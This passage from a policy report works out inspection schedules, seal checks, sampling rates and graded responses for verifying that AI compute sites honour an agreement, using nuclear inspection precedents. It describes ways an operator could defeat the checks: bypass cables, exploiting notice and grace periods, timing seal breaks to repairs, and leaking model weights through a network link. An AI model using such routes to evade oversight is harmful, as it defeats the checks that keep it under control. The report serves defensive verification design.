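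Since 31 March 2025, a business has had to set the interval between payment terminal inspections through a written risk analysis because, according to the standard, it knows its own environment best. For example, a terminal in an unsupervised public place may need more frequent checks than one beside a cashier. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.x* (2023) suggests inspecting terminals at least once a month and reviewing the analysis every year. It also suggests checking online payment pages for tampering every week, which software can do without a site visit.

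A business that uses payment terminals sets the inspection interval through its own risk analysis, and an assessor confirms that the analysis is complete and justifies the interval. This is reasonable for a shop, which is usually harmed when a criminal tampers with its terminals. An AI operator might do the tampering itself, so a verifier could use the operator's risk analysis as evidence but should not let it determine the interval. The question of how much notice to give does not arise for payment terminals because the business's own staff inspect them.

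### Checks on exported AI chips

The closest existing practice for AI hardware is the US end-use check. Officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that an exported product is where the buyer said it would be and is being used for the declared purpose. They look mainly for smuggling rather than tampering.

The sampling formula also shows how many sites officials would need to visit. Suppose US companies have sent chips to 1,000 foreign sites, and ten of the sites have secretly resold theirs. If a visit to one of those ten always reveals the resale, officials would have to visit about 260 sites for a 95% chance of finding at least one. With only 20 visits, the chance would be 18%.

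Location verification could cover every chip without a visit. One method is to send the chip a message and time its signed reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The reply time can show that a chip is not on another continent, but not which building it is in or whether its enclosure is intact. The method also fails if someone has copied the chip's signing key to another device.

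Pings are one of the methods the Commerce Department could choose under the Chip Security Act. Shortly before a House committee approved the bill in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster says the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

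In early December 2026 the bill had not yet passed. It was part of the annual defence package, which Eastland notes has passed every year for half a century. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so it might not take effect until late 2027.

Rehman objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice, so a buyer could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The objection is strongest for equipment that is easy to hide. It is weaker for resold chips, because the buyer cannot easily produce them for an announced visit, although it could borrow others if auditors do not check serial numbers.

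### What a sample of 370 would cost

Inspectors' time on site depends mainly on how long each check takes. The table gives the time on site for rounds of 370 servers, assuming that inspectors work in pairs and have six hours a day for checks, after security screening and paperwork.

| Time for each check | Inspector-days per round | Inspector-days a year, quarterly rounds | Inspector-days a year, monthly rounds |
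|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 41 | 123 |
| 15 minutes | 31 | 123 | 370 |
| 1 hour | 123 | 493 | 1,480 |

Five minutes might be enough to find a server, scan its label and compare its seal with a photograph. Fifteen minutes would also allow inspectors to trace the cables, and an hour might be enough to open the server and reseal it.

Travel and reporting add to these figures. If four pairs of inspectors carry out each round and each inspector spends three extra days on it, the total with 15-minute checks is about 220 inspector-days a year for quarterly rounds and 660 for monthly ones. Quarterly rounds would therefore need about one full-time inspector, and monthly rounds about three. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector a year, they would need about 1.5 and 4.5.

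Inspectors' salaries are small compared with the cost of 10,000 AI servers, so they are unlikely to decide the sample size. The prover may care more about how much access inspectors get. Even with quarterly rounds, inspectors would spend more than twice as long on site as the 50 person-days that the IAEA can spend at a sealed store.

A verifier could reduce the work by spreading the sample over the year. If the violation it fears needs 100 servers for a year, four rounds of 93 servers would take only about 31 inspector-days on site in total. Alternatively, a resident pair of inspectors could cover 370 servers a quarter by checking six each working day, which would take about an hour and a half. They would need little travel and could choose each day's servers without notice. But they might become too friendly with the operator's staff, and they would have far more time to collect secrets.

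### Balancing short notice against the prover's secrets

The harm from advance notice depends on how quickly the operator can hide the evidence. Suppose an operator has attached bypass cables to 100 of its 10,000 servers, and five technicians each need half an hour to restore a server. With two hours' notice, they can restore 20. Inspectors who sample 370 servers would still have a 91% chance of finding at least one of the remaining 80, compared with 95% without notice. With a day's notice, the technicians could restore all 100 in ten hours, and the inspectors would find nothing.

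A day's notice makes little difference if attaching the cable broke a seal that the operator cannot repair or replace.

The prover may legitimately need time before an inspection to find escorts, clear screens, lock away documents and move sensitive work off the servers that inspectors will open. It could do some of this in advance by keeping trained escorts on duty and covering equipment that inspectors never need to see. The IAEA lets states arrange managed access to protect commercial and other sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still do the checks they need. Under a special arrangement for some uranium enrichment plants, its inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice while the operator protects the details of the technology.

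An AI agreement could follow New START and give notice in two steps. The verifier would announce its visit a day ahead but name the servers to be inspected only when its inspectors arrived. This would give the prover time to find escorts without revealing the sample. To stop the operator from restoring every server during that day, the agreement could prohibit opening racks or moving cables after the announcement, except in an emergency. Cameras would show whether anyone had broken this rule.

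If the prover wants no inspectors inside, Shavit suggests taking the selected chips to a neutral site after removing storage and other sensitive parts. Removing the sample of 370 servers would take 3.7% of the fleet out of service. If each monthly round lasted a week, this would reduce the fleet's computing over the year by about 0.9%. But removing a server and taking out its storage would, like a repair, interrupt the record of its contents unless an inspector watched.

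Most seal checks do not require looking inside the enclosure. An inspector can photograph the seal on a weight store without gaining access to the weights, so the prover has less reason to ask for notice. A reasonable agreement might allow exterior checks within an hour or two of a request and require a day's notice before inspectors open anything.

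## Writing the inspection schedule and the response to a failed check

Staff and inspectors need a schedule that specifies the number of days between inspections, the condition the equipment must be in, what to do if it fails a check, and how long they have to do it. The technical specifications of nuclear plants set all of this out in a standard form that an AI agreement could copy.

### The parts of an entry

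NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* describes the current format for trainees. Each entry starts with the required condition. One table then lists what can go wrong, the required action and the time allowed, and another lists the checks and their intervals. A companion volume, called the bases, gives the reasons for the requirements, and trainees learn to always consult it before settling a question about one.

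The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors cover the shutdown margin, which measures how firmly the control rods and other absorbers can hold the reactor shut down. Staff typically check it every 24 hours. If the margin is outside the limits, they have 15 minutes to start adding boron, which absorbs neutrons.

An AI agreement should record the basis of each inspection interval with particular care. Many intervals would depend on assumptions about chip speed, training methods and inspectors' skill, and when an assumption changes, the parties need to know which intervals to recalculate.

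The required condition should also cover whatever the equipment depends on. The NRC considers a nuclear plant system operable only if the power, cooling, lubrication and instruments it needs are also working. By the same standard, a tamper-responding enclosure with a dead battery would fail to meet its required condition even if its seal were intact. IAEA inspectors likewise examine the seal, the way it is attached and the container.

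### Which nuclear rules suit a possible cheater

Under the NRC's rules, a failure counts from the moment staff discover it, whether they are doing a scheduled check or walking past. This rule would suit an AI site well, because a technician who notices a broken seal on Tuesday would have to report it that day, even if the next inspection is months away. The IAEA also expects to be told by the fastest means available when somebody breaks a seal by accident or in an emergency.

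The time allowed for action starts at discovery, so a cheating operator can claim to have only just noticed the problem. An AI agreement should instead count the time from the earliest record of the problem in the seal's electronic log or camera footage, and treat a late report as a separate violation.

Three other nuclear rules would need changing:

- Staff can normally abandon a required action once the condition is restored. Reopening a valve removes the danger, but attaching a new seal to an AI enclosure may hide what happened, so the investigation has to continue.
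- Staff do not have to check equipment that is already out of service. An AI operator could declare servers broken and keep using them. They should stay in the sample until an inspector has seen them disconnected.
- Equipment can return to service when its own staff have done the required checks. A repaired AI server should wait until an inspector has resealed it.

The NRC's default rule is worth copying almost unchanged. If staff cannot complete a required action in time, or no action is specified for the situation, they must begin shutting the reactor down within an hour and reach successive stages of shutdown within 7, 13 and 37 hours. At an AI site, any failure without a specified response could lead to a pause, so an operator would gain nothing by finding a case the drafters overlooked.

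#### Grace periods

A scheduled check at a nuclear plant is on time if staff do it within 1.25 times the required interval, counted from the previous check. A 92-day check can take place up to 115 days after the previous one. The NRC says the extension is for unforeseen circumstances, not for convenience. It does not apply to one-off checks.

A prover who knows about a grace period can plan to use it. In the earlier example of a 29-day hidden training run, inspectors must arrive within 15 days of the start. A 14-day interval meets this deadline, but a 25% extension lengthens the interval to 17.5 days, which is too long. The prover may also be able to create the unforeseen circumstance, for instance by closing the building after a false fire alarm.

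The written interval should therefore be a strict maximum. The verifier can get flexibility by inspecting early, for example on a secret date between the 8th and 13th day.

#### Missed checks

Nuclear rules have come to allow more time for completing a missed check. The NRC once concluded that 24 hours was acceptable when staff would otherwise have had less than 24 hours to act. Later rules allowed 24 hours or one full interval, whichever was shorter. The industry then proposed allowing whichever was longer, with a risk evaluation for any delay beyond 24 hours (TSTF's *Missed Surveillance Requirements*). The Grand Gulf plant's licence contains the longer allowance (NRC's *Surveillance Requirement (SR) Applicability*). The NRC's 2021 standard version adds that staff must have a reasonable expectation that the equipment will pass.

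This would be dangerous for an AI enclosure, although it is sensible for equipment that nearly always passes and that nobody wants to fail. If checks were due every 14 days, the last one could be 17.5 days old when somebody noticed the next was overdue, and the delay could add another 14. The total of 31.5 days is longer than the hidden training run.

An AI agreement should instead consider who caused the delay. If the prover refused entry, the condition should fail immediately. If the verifier's inspectors did not turn up, the site should be able to continue for a short time with remote checks. Otherwise, the verifier could stop the prover's work by not sending inspectors.

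Sometimes a visit can't take place and neither side is at fault, as in a pandemic. The operator could then lengthen the safe gap between visits by switching off equipment. If remote power readings confirmed that half the accelerators were off, the fastest hidden run would take 58 days instead of 29, and the longest safe gap would grow from about 15 days to 44.

### A schedule for one site

The imagined site has 10,000 individually sealed accelerators, 200 monitoring devices and one weight enclosure. The aim is a 95% chance of finding tampering early enough to stop it. The inputs below are assumptions, which the parties to a real agreement would have to replace with measured or negotiated values.

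| Assumed input | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed of each accelerator | 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation |
| Forbidden training run | 10^25 operations |
| Accelerators behind each monitoring device | 50 |
| Largest diversion that working monitors would miss | 1,000 accelerators |
| Detection probability per check, d | 0.8, with independent misses |
| Inspection, analysis and response | 14 days |
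| Time to leak the weights through the permitted link | 7.5 days |
| Time to disconnect the weight store after a failed check | 1 day |
| Failure rate of a monitoring device | 0.01 a year |
| Failure rate of the key-erasing circuit | 0.05 a year |
| Acceptable share of time with an unnoticed fault | 0.1% |

With 1,000 diverted accelerators, the run takes 290 days, which leaves inspectors about 275 days to arrive, so two rounds a year are frequent enough. The operator's best choice is to divert about 760, because the run then takes just over a year and still only one round comes in time. By the sampling formula, a random sample of 50 accelerators has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 760.

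If the operator tampers with all 200 monitoring devices, it can use the whole site and finish the run in 29 days, so the inspection interval has to be about 14 days. The worst case is again a little below the maximum, at about 140 devices. The run then takes about six weeks, with one inspection round in time, and a sample of six devices has a better than 95% chance of finding at least one that has been tampered with.

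Somebody could open the weight enclosure and plant a device that leaks the compressed weights through the 3-megabit link in the earlier example. The leak would take 7.5 days, and disconnecting the store takes one day, which leaves 6.5 days to detect the opening. If each check has a probability d of 0.8 of detecting it, two checks have a 96% chance. The seal therefore needs a check every three days, so that two fit within the 6.5 days.

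The earlier formula for accidental failures gives test intervals of 73 days for the monitoring devices and 15 days for the key-erasing circuit, rounded down here to 60 and 14 days. In its *Request to Revise Technical Specifications*, one plant operator also assumed that a hidden fault lasts for half the test interval, and doubled the failure rates as a precaution.

| Required condition | Check | Longest interval | Basis | Action if the condition fails | Time allowed |
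|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator seals are intact and match the register | 50 seals, drawn at random on arrival | 6 months | Hidden run of 290 days or more | Disconnect the accelerator, then re-verify or replace it | 24 hours to disconnect, 7 days to finish |
| Monitoring devices are sealed | 6 devices, drawn at random on arrival | 14 days | Hidden run of 29 days | Pause the 50 accelerators behind the device | 24 hours |
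| Monitoring devices respond to a test signal | Remote test of all 200 | 60 days | Failure rate | Replace the device, and pause its accelerators if no second device covers them | 24 hours to pause, 7 days to replace |
| The weight enclosure's seal is intact | Exterior inspection | 3 days | Leak lasting 7.5 days | Disconnect the store and replace its keys | 24 hours |
| The key-erasing circuit works | Test with a dummy key | 14 days | Failure rate | Post guards from both sides, then repair the circuit | 15 minutes for guards, 24 hours for repair |
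| Cameras and alarms cover the doors, cables and weight store | Status signal every minute | Continuous | Moving a cable or copying to a drive takes minutes | Send guards from both sides | 5 minutes |

There is a precedent for the status signals in the IAEA's practice of regularly collecting data on the health of its equipment, so that it can find failures or tampering early enough to meet its deadlines.

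The verifier can announce the dates of the seal checks but should name the units it will check only on arrival. It should also make some unannounced visits to check anything the operator could fix beforehand.

### How the schedule changes if the assumptions are wrong

The next table shows what happens if inspectors notice tampering only 40% of the time, or if a tamperer needs only half as long. A year of progress in training methods, or faster chips, could halve that time.

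| Check | Original schedule | d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | Tamperer needs half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator seals | 50 every 6 months | 100 every 6 months | 50 every 3 months |
| Monitoring-device seals | 6 every 14 days | 12 every 14 days | 6 every 7 days, with a faster pause |
| Weight enclosure's seal | Every 3 days | Every day | Every day |
| Tests for accidental faults | Every 60 or 14 days | No change | No change |
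| Physical seal checks a year | About 380 | About 880 | About 880 |

In a large fleet, inspectors can offset a lower d, the chance that a check detects tampering, by sampling more units. With only one weight enclosure, they have to inspect it more often instead. Six checks at d = 0.4 give about the same overall chance of detection as two at 0.8, but only if each check has an independent chance of success. If someone has found a way to open the seal without leaving detectable traces, repeated checks will all miss it, and the verifier needs a different seal.

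If the tamperer's time halves, the monitoring devices become the weak point, because a run of 14.5 days leaves only half a day beyond the 14 days for inspection, analysis and response. The schedule then works only if the parties agree in advance to pause the affected accelerators while the cause is still in dispute. If the pause takes effect within three days of the inspectors' arrival, they have about 11 days to arrive, and weekly visits are enough.

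The original schedule takes little inspection time. At the earlier pace of 15 minutes a check, 380 checks would take about 32 inspector-days a year. Travel is the larger burden. If a short visit counts as a full day, as it does for the IAEA, the weight enclosure alone would take about 122 inspector-days a year. A resident inspector or a remotely read electronic seal would make more sense for that enclosure.

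### When to lengthen or shorten an interval

The best reason to lengthen an interval is new evidence that the verifier would notice tampering. Suppose a separate team tampers with 59 seals in blind tests and inspectors find all of them. The verifier could then plan with d at 0.95. One check of the weight enclosure would be as good as the two that the schedule assumed, so the interval could rise from three days to six. The accelerator sample could fall from 50 to about 42.

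Better sensors are also a good reason to make fewer inspection visits, if they work independently of the seal. The NRC has reviewed whether a digital safety system's self-diagnostics give as much confidence as manual checks. Under the applicable guidance, periodic tests should also confirm that the self-tests work. An AI verifier should likewise require periodic tests of its sensors before cutting any visits.

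The IAEA used to keep inspectors at some reactor and storage sites continuously while operators moved spent fuel into dry storage, and the inspectors sometimes waited days or weeks when equipment broke. It replaced most of that work with cameras, remote monitoring and unannounced inspections. Before such a change, field trials can show whether an operator can let inspectors in within the agreed time.

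A clean record on its own is much weaker evidence. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator is tampering. If each check has a 40% chance of detecting the tampering (d = 0.4), three clean checks lower that estimate to about 2%. If the operator uses a method that each check has only a 5% chance of detecting, they lower it only to about 9%. The verifier cannot tell from the record which detection rate applies. NEI's rule of three satisfactory checks before another extension is a reasonable minimum, but it should not be sufficient.

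Intervals should get shorter after any of the following:

- *An unexplained broken seal.* The verifier halves the interval for that type of equipment until it has an explanation.
- *A change of staff.* New managers or repair contractors may have different loyalties. New inspectors may also have a lower d, so they should pass blind tests before the verifier relies on them.
- *A newly published attack.* The verifier treats d as zero for the affected seals until testers have tried the attack, and relies on cameras and guards in the meantime.
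- *Faster chips or better training methods.* The parties recalculate the tamperer's time.

The verifier should be able to shorten an inspection interval immediately, but lengthening one should require both sides' agreement and happen one step at a time. The prover also needs protection, since a verifier could use a series of scares to obtain daily access. A shortened interval could lapse after 90 days unless the verifier gives a new reason.

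### Why almost every alarm will be false

If 0.5% of the site's 10,000 accelerator seals break by accident each year, they will cause 50 false alarms a year, or about one a week. If the verifier expects one deliberate opening every hundred years, it should expect only about one alarm in 5,000 to be real.

No data support the figure of one deliberate opening per hundred years. If they happened once every ten years, about one alarm in 500 would be real, which is still too few for a broken seal to justify an accusation.

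The arithmetic also assumes that somebody notices every break. If nobody looked at the seals for a year, a random sample of 50 would have a 22% chance of containing at least one accidental break. Staff therefore need to report breaks as they happen. This keeps accidental breaks out of the inspectors' samples, and an unreported break is more suspicious than a reported one.

Other evidence can considerably change the odds that an opening was deliberate. The verifier multiplies those odds by how many times more often the evidence accompanies deliberate openings than accidental ones. Suppose a second sensor, such as a camera or a light detector inside the enclosure, registers 90% of deliberate openings but also gives a signal in 1% of accidental breaks. If it signals, the original odds are multiplied by 90, which raises the chance that the opening was deliberate to one in 57.

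Timing also helps distinguish accidental breaks from deliberate openings, because most accidents probably happen when technicians are working nearby. The table is based on the assumption that the site's records include a repair at the time of 90% of accidental breaks but only 20% of deliberate openings.

| Evidence | Chance that the opening was deliberate |
|---|---|
| Broken seal only | 1 in 5,000 |
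| Broken seal during a recorded repair | 1 in 22,500 |
| Broken seal with no recorded repair | 1 in 630 |
| Broken seal and a signal from the second sensor | 1 in 57 |
| Broken seal, second signal and no recorded repair | 1 in 8 |

The last row assumes that the second sensor's false signals are unrelated to repairs. Accidents would produce this combination only once in 20 years, so the verifier could investigate it thoroughly. But investigating only this combination would miss 28% of deliberate openings, mostly those timed to coincide with a repair. An operator who knew that the verifier ignored breaks during repairs would schedule more repairs. Every broken seal therefore needs some response, even if it takes little effort.

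Clusters of broken seals are harder to interpret. If accidents were independent, they would break three seals in the same week among the 50 accelerators behind one monitoring device only about once in 5,000 years. Suppose half of all deliberate openings would produce such a cluster, resulting in one deliberate cluster every 200 years. About 96% of clusters would then be deliberate.

But accidents are often not independent. A cooling fault, a bad batch of seals or a careless technician could easily cause three seals to break together. If such accidents happened once every two years, only about 1% of clusters would be deliberate. That is still 50 times the figure for a single broken seal, so a cluster is worth a quick search for a shared cause. If the cooling was normal, the seals came from different batches and nobody was working in the row, the verifier has much more reason to suspect tampering.

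The parties can also agree on a yearly budget for accidental breaks. Cankaya suggests one for faults in the computers that audit AI workloads, because a hostile verifier could deliberately trigger faults and leak one bit of information each time. If accidental seal breaks average 50 a year, the yearly total would exceed 67 by chance in fewer than 1% of years. The IAEA gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false-alarm probability in its statistical tests. A budget of 67 would not reveal just one deliberate opening, but an operator who had to open 760 enclosures would exceed it more than eleven times over.

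### Graded responses

A single broken seal is weak evidence, so the first response should be automatic and require little effort. Stronger evidence should lead to more intrusive steps.

| Response | Trigger | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseal and re-verify | One broken accelerator seal, with no other sign of entry | The operator disconnects the accelerator, and an inspector re-verifies or replaces it and attaches a new seal | 24 hours to disconnect, 7 days to finish |
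| Widen the sample | A second sensor agrees, no repair explains the break, or the operator did not report it | Inspectors check 370 more accelerators | 7 days |
| Pause the workload | A second suspicious unit, an unexplained cluster, or a break at a monitoring device or the weight enclosure | The operator stops the affected accelerators or disconnects the weight store | 24 hours |
| Refer to the parties | Refused access, missing evidence, or no explanation | The governments receive the evidence and decide what to do | Immediately for refused access, otherwise 14 days |

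Nuclear plants already respond differently to one fault than to several. If one control rod is out of line, the NRC's standard specifications require staff to reduce power to 75% or less within two hours, keep checking the shutdown margin, and re-examine the safety analysis within five days. If more than one is out of line, staff must take the reactor out of power operation within six hours.

Widening the sample also follows IAEA practice, which is to calculate an additional sampling plan when inspectors find a defect. At the imagined site, 370 further checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered accelerator if 100 were tampered with. Four pairs of inspectors could finish them in about four days.

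A pause loses little computing if it affects only the equipment in doubt. If the 200 monitoring devices had the same accident rate as the accelerators, about one of their seals would break each year. Pausing the 50 accelerators behind that device for a week would reduce the site's yearly computing by about 0.01%. Pausing the whole site for a week would reduce it by 1.9%, and doing so for each of the 50 yearly accelerator alarms would keep the site shut for almost the whole year. The agreement should therefore specify how much equipment each kind of alarm can stop.

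### Restoring trust in the equipment

When a seal is broken or camera coverage has a gap, the IAEA verifies the material again rather than treating the failure as proof that somebody has taken it. It can also use seals to isolate unverified material until inspectors have measured it.

Isolation would work equally well for AI hardware, but verification would not, because inspectors cannot fully re-examine a chip.

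After a serious break, the safest remedy is to replace the accelerator with one whose history the verifier knows. With 50 accidental breaks, replacing every affected accelerator would use up 0.5% of the fleet each year. The operator could keep the replaced accelerators for work that needs less assurance, outside the sealed area and under a separate compute limit. For breaks with an obvious innocent cause, such as a knock caught on camera, the parties might accept an inspection and a new seal instead.

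Replacement does not help if someone may have copied the weights. The verifier should assume the model could be running elsewhere and look for it by other means.

### Deciding between error and malice

A check in Cankaya's auditing system can fail in three ways. If the prover cannot produce a record that matches the fingerprint it committed to earlier, it fails outright. If repeating the computation gives a different result, the cause could be a false description of the work, a technical problem or a forbidden workload, so the parties investigate. If the two sides' computers produce different outputs, they release no result, and the mismatch triggers an investigation.

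The same distinctions could apply to enclosures. Refusing access or losing a seal that should be in storage would count against the prover without further inquiry. A broken seal would lead to an investigation. If the verifier's sensor registered an opening and the prover's did not, both sides would preserve their data and examine the two sensors before deciding whether anyone had opened the enclosure.

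Cankaya leaves the content of an investigation out of his design because it is partly a political question. One possible sequence starts with evidence that reveals few secrets:

1. Both sides photograph the seal in place, then put it in a bag that carries a seal from each.
2. They compare the seal's log with the repair records and camera images for the same hours.
3. A laboratory examines the seal with both sides present, looking for signs of heat, tools or substitution.
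4. Inspectors interview the people who were nearby and examine the equipment inside.
5. A panel that neither side controls gives a finding by a fixed date.

The examination in the third step should include a few intact seals from the same batch, without the laboratory knowing which is which. Otherwise its staff may find signs of tampering because they expect to.

A panel may not always be able to reach the finding of either error or malice that Cankaya wants. At Doel 4, the authorities concluded that somebody had probably opened the valve deliberately, but never found out who. A panel forced to choose between the two might accuse an innocent operator or clear a guilty one.

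A third finding, "unexplained", would avoid this, provided it had consequences of its own. The equipment would lose its verified status, the operator would pay to replace it, and the inspection interval would halve. None of these consequences would require proof of guilt. After several unexplained cases in a short period, the parties could treat the pattern as a violation even if no single case proved one. They would have to agree on the number beforehand, because the prover will dispute any limit set afterwards.
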